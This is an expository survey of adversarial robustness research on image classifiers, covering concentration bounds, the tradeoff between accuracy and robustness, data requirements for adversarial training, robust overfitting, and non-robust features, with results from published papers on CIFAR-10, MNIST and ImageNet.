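MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, and both datasets have ten classes. Networks were still far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 pictures, which lowers U. They called the question in their title ill-posed because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

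### Changes that stay among ordinary pictures

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided the problem of clustered pixels by making their assumption about a generator. A generator g turns a list z of d random numbers, each from a normal distribution, into a picture g(z). It is smooth if a small change in z causes only a small change in the picture. Suppose moving z by some distance moves the picture by at most L times that distance. Then, if no class has more than half of the pictures, a random picture is within a distance η of a different answer with probability at least

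1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

With η = 2L this is 83%. If pictures are scaled to a typical size of about √d, a change of 2L with L = 1 is 20% of a picture's size when d is 100, but only 2% when d is 10,000.

The same geometry helps explain why adversarial changes transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of pictures, the share guaranteed to have a single change that fools both is only 2δ lower than the share guaranteed for one classifier. With 5% disagreement, at least 73% of pictures have a shared adversarial change of size 2L.

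But the theorem covers every change in a classifier's answer, including correct changes. If a small step turns a picture that people call a cat into one they call a dog, a perfect classifier must change its answer too. The bound therefore applies to people as well as networks. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that either small changes can fool people, or no smooth generator with very many dimensions can describe natural images.

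They distinguish attacks that may change the pixels freely from attacks that must produce another picture the generator can make, and they call robustness to the second kind in-distribution robustness. The table gives their measurements on CIFAR-10, using a generator with d = 100. Each distance is how far an attack must be able to move a picture to change the answer on a quarter of the pictures, as a fraction of a typical picture's size.

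| Network | Ordinary error | Change within the generator's pictures | Unrestricted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG, ordinary training | 5.5% | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| Wide residual network, ordinary training | 3.9% | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide residual network, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The smallest unrestricted changes that fool the ordinary wide network are about thirty times smaller than the smallest changes restricted to pictures the generator can produce, so most of the network's weakness is in directions along which ordinary pictures don't vary. Adversarial training increased the size of the unrestricted changes needed tenfold, but that of the restricted ones by only 40%. The unrestricted changes were still fifty times smaller than the theoretical limit. That limit is uncertain because it uses an estimate of the generator's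 smoothness, but the geometry it describes is very unlikely to be what kept these networks from being more robust.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that a classifier can nearly close the difference between the two kinds of attack if, like Defense-GAN, it classifies the generated picture nearest to its input. If an attacker moves a picture by r, the nearest generated picture is at most r from the altered version, because the generator can produce the original. It is therefore at most 2r from the original, and the attack fails if every generated picture within that distance gets the same answer as the original. The proof requires an exact search, which Defense-GAN lacked, and a generator that covers the real pictures.

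### How far concentration explains errors on photographs

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises an objection to these arguments. Most points in a high-dimensional region are near its boundary, but natural pictures of a class may be a tiny fraction of everything the network assigns to that class. If they all lie deep inside the region, the argument about most points doesn't apply to them. Salvatore and colleagues later estimated that a class's natural pictures have about 20 dimensions, while the region a network confidently assigns to that class has about 3,060.

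Gilmer and colleagues checked their own argument on MNIST, whose pictures vary far more in some directions than in others. They imagined a region of errors along the direction of greatest variation. It contained 1% of the digits but was 6.59 away from a typical digit. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, yet its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. A theorem based only on the error rate therefore can't explain why the network's errors were so close. Along a direction with little variation, a region containing just 0.01% of the digits was 0.084 away on average, much as Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries would predict.

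Random noise connects ordinary errors more closely to adversarial ones. Gilmer and colleagues noted that good image classifiers make mistakes on pictures with enough visible noise, and Ford and colleagues pursued this link in 2019. If the decision boundary near a picture is flat and at a distance D, noise with standard deviation σ per colour value pushes the picture across it with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 away, although the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.5, in a picture with 3,072 colour values.

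The isoperimetric inequality applies exactly to the noisy copies, even if the boundary isn't flat, because the noise is normally distributed by construction. If 1% of the copies are misclassified, at least half of them are within 0.23 of an error. This holds however natural pictures are distributed. A classifier's mistakes under noise are therefore a useful warning sign, since a network that makes them can't be robust to small changes of noisy pictures. How close the original picture is to an error still depends on the shape of the boundary.

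The 2026 text *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the bound for the spheres as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself. That seems right. Concentration shows that a classifier can have a very low error rate and still have errors near almost every input, but the measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 show a large gap between the networks' robustness and the proven limits.

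### When accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, gave an argument that doesn't depend on errors being close together. They constructed data for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, even with unlimited training data. Tramèr and Boneh later used the same design, with one strong feature and d weak ones, for their conflict between norms. The class y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the features are:

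x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the strong feature x₁ is right 95% of the time. A single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, but the sign of the weak features' average is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features.

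As in Tramèr and Boneh's example, an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class but can't reverse the strong one. This attack lowers the accuracy of the classifier that averages the weak features from 99.9% to 0.1%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove the bound for every classifier by comparing how it behaves when the strong feature and the weak ones indicate the same class with how it behaves when they conflict. Let a be the probability that the classifier chooses the other class when they agree, and b the probability that it chooses the strong feature's class when they conflict, averaged over the two classes.

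Without an attack, the weak features point to the true class. The two kinds of feature agree with probability p, and the classifier then errs with probability a. They conflict with probability 1 − p, and it errs when it sides with the strong feature. Therefore

clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong class. With probability p the strong feature is still right, so the two conflict, and the classifier is right only if it sides with the strong feature. Otherwise both point to the wrong class, and it is right only if it answers against both:

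accuracy under this attack = p·b + (1 − p)·a

If the clean error is at most δ, accuracy under attack can't exceed δ·p/(1 − p), because p is at least one half. With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. To keep its clean error at 1%, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts, and under attack those are the cases it needs to get right. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 100% it is zero. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

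### The theorem and trained networks

The theorem gives a reason adversarial training might lower clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on similar data, an ordinary linear classifier exceeds 99% clean accuracy but falls below 1% under attack, while an adversarially trained one gives the weak features no weight. They saw the same behaviour in a linear classifier trained to distinguish 5s from 7s in MNIST, where adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the class was below a threshold set by the budget. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels made the classifier more robust than adversarial training on all pixels.

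Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when the training set was small, apparently because the attacked digits served as extra training data. As the training set grew, the benefit disappeared and then became a loss. If a shortage of data were the only reason for the loss of clean accuracy, the loss should have shrunk with more data.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ordinary ImageNet models and finds that more accurate ones tend to be easier to fool. On its fitted curve for the ℓ∞ norm, the change needed to fool a model with 80% accuracy is about half as large as for one with 70%. One possible reason is that higher accuracy requires more sensitivity to small details, such as those that distinguish similar dog breeds. But these models also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't show that accuracy itself caused the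 weakness.

The theorem is much less successful at explaining the robustness gap. On the constructed data, the most robust classifier has no gap at all, since it scores 95% with and without an attack. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of Tsipras and colleagues look quite different:

| Budget, ℓ∞ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost to adversarial training | Robustness gap |
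|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 2.56 points | 19.72 points |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 5.66 points | 28.75 points |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 12.63 points | 37.64 points |

Depending on the budget, the gap is about three to eight times the loss of clean accuracy. Even if these networks still use some weak features, something else must account for most of the gap. On the theorem's constructed data, a classifier with 96% clean and 76% robust accuracy would still use some weak features, but giving up one more point of clean accuracy would raise the limit on its robust accuracy by 19 points. In the TRADES experiments, the network's last two-point loss of clean accuracy came with a gain of only one point in robust accuracy.

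### Whether the classes are far enough apart

The conflict arises because the two classes overlap within the attacker's budget, ε. After the attack, the weak features of one class have the same distribution as those of the other. This can't happen if pictures of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. An altered picture of a cat is at most ε from the original, so it is more than ε from every picture of a dog. No altered picture could have come from both classes, so a classifier could in principle label them all correctly.

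Yang and colleagues measured these distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They found that pictures of different classes in standard image datasets are further apart than twice the usual budget, and concluded that accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle on these datasets. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, twice the budget is about 0.063, so two pictures are far enough apart if just one of their 3,072 colour values differs by more than that.

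This is good evidence that the labels of the collected pictures don't contradict each other, but weaker evidence about new pictures. The data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though the theorem proves that no classifier is both accurate and robust on the whole distribution. With 10,000 weak features, two random inputs typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, while twice the attacker's budget is only 0.12, so a finite sample of the two classes would look well separated. A classifier that memorised the sample would be robust on it but could still fail on new inputs.

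Human vision is more convincing evidence about photographs. People still recognise most pictures after changes of 8/255, so the changes must leave enough information to identify the class. Tsipras and colleagues accept that people are robust, but point out that machines are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier might lose the last few points of clean accuracy, but it would not have to lose another 20 or 30 points under attack.

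### Existence, data and training

A claim that the gap is unavoidable can mean that no accurate and robust classifier exists, that nobody could learn one from the available pictures, or that current training doesn't produce one. One of these can be true while another is false. For the spheres, a perfect classifier exists, and training the network with 500 coefficients on 50 million points produced one, but training it on a million points did not.

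Training can also move a network away from a good solution. Gilmer and colleagues started the same network with coefficients that classified every point correctly. During training, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack found adversarial examples again. The average cross-entropy loss could still fall because the network could become more confident on typical points, and inputs near the axes were too rare to affect the average.

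None of the proofs shows that an accurate and robust classifier for photographs is impossible at the usual perturbation budgets. Progress since 2018 is further evidence against a hard limit near the early results. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 CIFAR-10 network had higher clean accuracy and much higher measured robust accuracy than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. Clean and robust accuracy may still conflict closer to 100%, but the 2017 network was far from that point.

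Some of the remaining loss probably comes from the training method, as Wang and colleagues' experiment on boundary pictures suggested. Some also seems to come from having too little training data, because much of the robustness of Mądry and colleagues' wide network did not carry over from training pictures to new ones. Researchers soon asked how many more pictures the network would have needed.

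## 2018–2023: more data for adversarial training

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) suggested that robust classifiers exist but take more examples to learn than classifiers that are only accurate. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified only 47% of attacked test pictures correctly, about 50 percentage points below its accuracy on attacked training pictures. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues had the same problem. On MNIST the gap was small. The usual remedy for a large gap is more training data.

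### Learning from one example

Schmidt and colleagues studied the question in a constructed problem called the Gaussian model. The class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has d features, and feature i follows a normal distribution with mean yθᵢ and standard deviation σ. The vector θ has Euclidean norm √d, so a typical θᵢ is about 1 in size. The learner doesn't know θ, but given a single example x of class y, it can use w = yx as its weights and classify a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′.

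Suppose there are 3,072 features, every θᵢ is 1 or −1, and σ is 3. Each weight is the correct value plus noise about three times as large, and more than a third of the weights have the wrong sign. The classifier is still almost never wrong on unaltered inputs, because the noise averages out over so many features. Its score for a new input averages about 1 per feature in the direction of the true class, which is nearly six standard deviations from zero.

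An attacker who may change every feature by ε can lower this score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, as in the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. Noise in the weights doesn't cancel in this sum because the sum ignores their signs. The average size is about 2.5, so with ε = 0.5 the attacker removes about 1.26 per feature, which is more than a feature contributes to the score on average. Accuracy falls to roughly 6%. With perfect weights, the average size would be 1, the attacker would remove only 0.5 per feature, and the classifier would almost never fail. So a robust classifier exists, but one training example isn't enough to find it.

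If the learner averages yx over n examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to σ/√n. With four examples, the attacker removes only 0.73 per feature, and accuracy under attack is above 99%. Clean accuracy only requires the weights to be right in total, while robust accuracy requires most of them to be roughly right individually. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy is therefore proportional to σ². One example is enough for clean accuracy as long as σ is at most a small multiple of d^(1/4). At that noise level, σ² is proportional to √d, so the number of examples needed for robust accuracy is too.

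Schmidt and colleagues proved that when σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, 64ε²√d examples suffice for 99% robust accuracy if ε is between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. If ε is smaller, one example is enough for robust accuracy too.

They also proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is the average of the yᵢxᵢ, multiplied by n/(σ² + n). The attacker can compute the same estimate, subtract it from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Given what the learner has seen, the two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is wrong about half the time. The attack is within the budget if no entry of the estimate exceeds ε in absolute value, which is very likely as long as n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d.

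### What √3,072 says about CIFAR-10

The theorem describes how the number of examples needed for robust training grows with the dimension. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55, but this doesn't mean that robust training needs 55 times as many pictures, because the actual number depends on the noise, the budget and the constants. Four examples were enough in the calculation above, although the number proven sufficient for ε = ¼ is 222.

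The factor also depends on how many examples clean accuracy needs. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) scales the same model so that clean accuracy takes n₀ examples instead of one. Robust accuracy then takes about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many. If n₀ were close to 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, √(d/n₀) would be about a quarter and the formula would predict no extra requirement. The Gaussian model shows that robustness can require more data, but it can't be used to work out how much more for photographs.

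Schmidt and colleagues noted that photographs may have less noise than they assumed in their model, and that a learner with suitable prior knowledge about images could need fewer examples. Their second constructed problem shows how much the number of examples needed depends on the type of data. Every feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class slightly more than half of the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 removes any change smaller than 1, and needs only one example to become both accurate and robust.

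MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a layer of thresholds greatly reduced the number of training digits that networks needed to be accurate under attack. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues found more direct evidence in an experiment on SVHN, a dataset with more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers. As they enlarged the training set, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

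### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training for too long can make a classifier less accurate under attack. Developers usually start with a high learning rate, which sets the size of changes to the parameters, and reduce it once or twice during training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked test pictures jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training pictures kept rising. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. Ordinary training rarely has this problem, and developers usually continue it for as long as they can.

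The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table gives accuracy under PGD:

| Test and budget | Best during training | End of training | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

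Early stopping, which means keeping the best version of the network reached during training, recovers essentially all of the decline. The developer has to choose that version without using the test images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to make the choice and reached 53.1% accuracy under attack with a small ResNet-18, compared with 53.3% when they chose by test accuracy.

Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from stopping training early. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, far above the network of Mądry and colleagues. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from ordinary PGD training in the same test. When they trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%.

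Other standard remedies for overfitting added almost nothing. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, cutout (which blanks out part of each picture) and mixup (which blends pairs of pictures), but the resulting networks peaked at no more than 53.7% accuracy under attack. Larger networks reached higher peaks but then declined in the same way. Only training on 500,000 additional unlabelled pictures helped substantially, raising the peak to 59.8%.

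Early stopping therefore doesn't replace more data. It prevents the late decline, but even at its best point in training, the CIFAR-10 network misclassified 43% of the attacked test pictures.

### Unlabelled pictures

The extra pictures came from Carmon and colleagues, who had used them for a method called robust self-training. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled pictures.
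2. Let this network label the unlabelled pictures.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, using the machine-made labels for the second.

Training on predicted labels works because a network needs far less labelled data to become accurate than to become robust. In the Gaussian model, even poor labels are enough. If two thirds of them are right, averaging the relabelled examples gives a third of the true θ plus noise that vanishes as the number of examples grows. Scaling all the weights by a third doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so it becomes robust with enough examples. Carmon and colleagues proved that all the extra data needed for robustness in this model can be unlabelled, although their bound on the total number of examples is larger by a constant factor.

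"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (2019) used 500,000 extra pictures for CIFAR-10. They came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10 itself, and any that closely resembled test pictures were removed. A network with 96.0% clean accuracy labelled them. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES on the enlarged set reached 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% under the paper's strongest PGD attack. The published TRADES network scored 84.9% and 55.4% even though it was deeper, so the improvement can't have come from a larger network. Ordinary training on the same 550,000 pictures gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, so the extra data helped against attack only in combination with adversarial training.

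SVHN has true labels for its extra pictures, so Carmon and colleagues could measure how much accuracy was lost by using machine-made labels instead. At a budget of 4/255, training on 73,000 labelled pictures gave 75.3% robust accuracy. Adding 531,000 pictures with machine-made labels raised this to 86.0%, only slightly below the 86.4% reached with their true labels.

Adding more training images brought diminishing returns on CIFAR-10, where 100,000 extra images gave about half the benefit of 500,000. Carmon and colleagues warn, however, that their training settings make the trend hard to judge.

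### Generated pictures

Few datasets come with a much larger collection of similar pictures. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tried to make better use of the original 50,000. One of their methods, CutMix, replaces part of one picture with part of another. Earlier work had found that such alterations did not improve on early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues found that they helped if the final network used a running average of its parameters during training. Averaging works best when the networks being averaged are about equally robust, and CutMix kept robustness from declining late in training.

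Rebuffi and colleagues also used three generative models that had learned only from the 50,000 training pictures and had each produced a million new ones. The best was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. To check whether the pictures were new, they looked for each one's closest match among the training set, the test set and the other new pictures. For CutMix, the closest match was a training picture 84% of the time and a test picture 4%. For the diffusion model, the figures were 22% and 20%, so its pictures were not just slight variations on the training set.

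Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks of two sizes on most of these sets, so the effect of the data can be separated from that of network size. The robust accuracies are measured at 8/255 using AutoAttack combined with another gradient attack, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Training pictures | WRN-28-10: clean | Robust | Gap | WRN-70-16: clean | Robust | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
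| Original 50,000 | 84.32% | 54.44% | 29.88 | 86.02% | 57.17% | 28.85 |
| Original with CutMix | 86.22% | 57.50% | 28.72 | 87.25% | 60.07% | 27.18 |
| Original and 1 million generated | 85.97% | 60.73% | 25.24 | 86.94% | 63.58% | 23.36 |
| Original and generated, with CutMix | 87.33% | 60.73% | 26.60 | 88.54% | 64.20% | 24.34 |
| Original and 500,000 collected | 89.42% | 63.05% | 26.37 | 90.51% | 65.88% | 24.63 |

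The generated pictures raised robust accuracy by 6.3 points on the smaller network and 6.4 on the larger one, and the collected pictures raised it by 8.6 and 8.7. Moving to the larger network added 2.7 to 2.9 points with each of the three training sets. The effects of extra data and network size are nearly additive, and the data accounts for 70% to 75% of the combined improvement.

The effect of adding data depends slightly on network size. When Rebuffi and colleagues added CutMix to the collected pictures, robust accuracy fell by one point on the smaller network and rose by 0.7 points on the larger one. They attribute this to the smaller network lacking the capacity to use such varied data.

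On CIFAR-10, generated pictures provided nearly three quarters of the benefit of half a million collected pictures, even though the diffusion model was trained on only the same 50,000 pictures. In the Gaussian model, they could not have helped beyond the proven limit, which applies to anything a learner can do with n examples, including fitting a generator to them and sampling from it. Ordinary adversarial training was evidently leaving much of the information in the CIFAR-10 training set unused, and the generator's design may also supply some of the prior knowledge that Schmidt and colleagues had in mind.

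In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated training images with a newer diffusion model. They reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 against perturbations of up to 8/255, without collecting any more images. These results were 4.58 and 8.03 points above the previous best. Some of the gain may come from other changes in training, because the comparison is with other groups' best networks.

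Improving the network's architecture gave smaller gains on CIFAR-10. *Robust Principles* (2023) raised a WideResNet-70-16's accuracy under AutoAttack from 65.02% to 66.33% this way. The same design principles added 4 to 9 points on ImageNet, so architecture seems to matter more there.

Diffusion models may help train classifiers in ways beyond generating images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to make its internal representations resemble the diffusion model's, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

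### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a theoretical reason why robustness might require large networks. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. A small L means that small changes to the input have little effect. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions so closely that it is partly fitting the noise. Then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

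L ≥ (η/s) · √(nd/p)

where s² is the variance of the noise in the labels and η is how far the average squared error lies below s². Fitting n examples takes only about n parameters, but a function of that size has an L of at least about √d. To keep L constant as d grows, the function needs about nd parameters.

The proof starts with a single smooth function, whose output in high dimensions is close to its average for nearly all inputs. The function therefore can't often be near +1 and also often near −1, and the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains about exp(p) noticeably different functions, so it is very unlikely to contain one that fits the labels unless p is at least about nd/L².

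The theorem assumes that inputs come from a distribution with the concentration property just described, or a mixture of such distributions. It also assumes that the labels contain noise, that the parameters are not enormous, and that changing the parameters slightly changes the function only slightly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) argues that a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough without the concentration assumption.

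Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real networks but called the comparison "highly speculative". Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so d should be a smaller, effective dimension. For MNIST, they estimated that nd is between 1 and 10 million, while the networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 to 100 billion, while robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet classifiers might therefore not exist yet because networks were too small.

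But the law explains the gap on CIFAR-10 poorly. Even if every colour value counts as a dimension, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The WideResNet-28-10 has 36 million parameters, which by the formula would only double the minimum L. With a realistic effective dimension, the network would already be large enough. The law also doesn't directly cover accuracy on new pictures, which the wide network of Mądry and colleagues lacked, or guarantee that a network above the minimum size will be robust. It concerns ℓ2 changes, while these tests use ℓ∞, though Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar law to hold there.

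The law does fit one observation, the success of early stopping against robust overfitting, which Bubeck and Sellke cite as support. The law applies only to functions that fit the noise in the training data, so a developer can avoid its conclusion by stopping training earlier.

### Robust Alignment

By 2026 some researchers were trying to get the benefit of extra data without adding any pictures. Wang and colleagues, who had found that attacking pictures near the decision boundary at full strength adds little robustness, combined weaker attacks on those pictures with a second idea. They wanted the network's internal representation to change in step with the picture. If an attack changes x to x + Δ, and h(x) is the representation at some layer, then for any μ between 0 and 1

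h(x + μΔ) − h(x) = μ · ( h(x + Δ) − h(x) )

Wang and colleagues describe a condition they call Robust Alignment, in which applying half of an attack's change to a picture should move every layer's representation half as far as the full change would. The final answer should stay the same, but the network can represent each version of the picture differently. They present the condition as a guiding aim that a developer can't train for directly.

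They alter each training picture in two ordinary ways, such as cropping it differently, and attack both versions. They then blend the two attacked pictures and train the network so that its answer to the blend matches its answers to the two unattacked versions, blended in the same proportions. They report higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, using networks up to a WideResNet-28-10.

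To justify the method theoretically, they return to the Gaussian model and prove that a learner can close the gap between clean and robust accuracy with a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d, much as Carmon and colleagues had shown. But the proof requires new, independent examples, while methods of this kind use altered copies of the training images, because comparisons of adversarial training conventionally rule out extra data. The theorem therefore motivates the method more than it explains why it works.

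### How much of the gap more data closes

Adversarially trained networks are already robust on most of their CIFAR-10 training images. If that robustness carried over to test images, little of the gap would remain, so in one sense nearly the whole gap is a failure to generalise. This doesn't show that any realistic amount of data would be enough to fix that failure.

The measured effect is much smaller. In experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, half a million collected pictures narrowed the gap by 3.5 points on the smaller network and 4.2 on the larger one, and a million generated pictures narrowed it by 4.6 and 5.5. These reductions are between an eighth and a fifth of the gap. Robust accuracy rose by more than the gap narrowed, because clean accuracy rose too. The effect was larger on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the extra pictures used by Carmon and colleagues cut the gap by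 more than two fifths, from 19.4 points to 11.1. House numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles, which may be why the extra pictures covered them better.

Extra data reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training more than it reduced the gap between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 scores 96.0% when trained on the original CIFAR-10 pictures and 96.4% when trained with the extra ones. Compared with these scores, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.7 points without the extra pictures and by 7.0 points with them. A shortage of data therefore explains a good part of why defended networks do worse on ordinary pictures, but on CIFAR-10 the additions tried up to 2021 left at least four fifths of the gap in place. A 2024 network from a scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues still had a gap of 20 points.

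## 2019 onwards: predictive features that small changes can reverse

Adversarially trained networks lose clean accuracy even with extra data. This may be because ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from patterns an attacker can easily reverse, like the weak features in the data Tsipras and colleagues constructed. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that photographs contain such patterns too, and that ordinary training makes networks rely on them.

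### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over all pictures. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful for some ρ > 0 if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

and γ-robustly useful for some γ > 0 if it is still correlated with the class after the worst allowed change:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

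A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0, so an attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

Tsipras and colleagues' data contain both kinds of feature. With the numbers used earlier, the strong feature has a usefulness of 0.90, and the average of the 10,000 weak features, once scaled, has 0.95. If an attacker changes every value by up to 0.06, the strong feature's usefulness falls to 0.84 and the average's falls to −0.95. Ordinary training therefore relies on the average because it is more useful without an attack, while adversarial training ignores it because an attacker can reverse it.

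Nobody can list the features of a deep network this way, so Ilyas and colleagues altered the training pictures and looked at what new networks learned from them.

### Removing the non-robust features

They began with a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Let g(x) be the output of its last internal layer, from which it computes the class scores. For each training picture x, they took another training picture at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent to minimise

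‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

After 1,000 steps, Ilyas and colleagues gave the resulting picture x_r the label of x. In x_r, the features that the robust network uses have about the same values as in x. The other features should keep roughly their values from the random starting picture, which are unrelated to the label. They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they used the same method to build a second dataset from the last layer of an ordinary network.

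| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robust" dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a partly robust network if the training pictures are altered, so the training method can't be the only cause of the vulnerability. Adversarial training still gave more than three times the accuracy at a budget of 0.5, so the experiment doesn't show that removing features from the data can replace it. Ilyas and colleagues traced part of this gap to robustness that did not carry over from training pictures to new ones, or from altered pictures to ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, the network scored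 77.3% on its own training pictures, 62.5% on test pictures altered in the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test pictures.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to make non-robust features the only useful ones. They changed a picture of a bird, for example, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5 so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a bird. After altering and relabelling the whole training set this way, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered, correctly labelled pictures.

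They chose the wrong labels in two ways. In one dataset, they assigned labels at random, so what a person sees in a picture had almost no connection with its label. In the other, they gave each class the label of the next class on the list, so every bird was labelled "cat". A network that learned from this second dataset to recognise birds by their visible shape would call real birds cats and score close to zero.

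The new networks scored 63.3% with random labels and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, they scored 87.9% and 64.4%, respectively.

With the fixed rule, the CIFAR-10 network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of test pictures. It had therefore learned mostly from the attacker's changes, even though visible shapes also predicted the labels in training. The result reversed when Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with an adversarially trained network, whose answers an attack of this size rarely alters. A network trained on those pictures gave the correct label to 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted label to 65.5%.

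The experiment shows that the attacker's changes contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help classify them. If the attack had only exploited quirks of one network, the new network would have learned nothing about real birds and cats. But the scores don't measure how much of an ordinary network's accuracy comes from these patterns. A network can reach 43.7% accuracy from fragile patterns alone and still rely mainly on other features when its training labels are correct.

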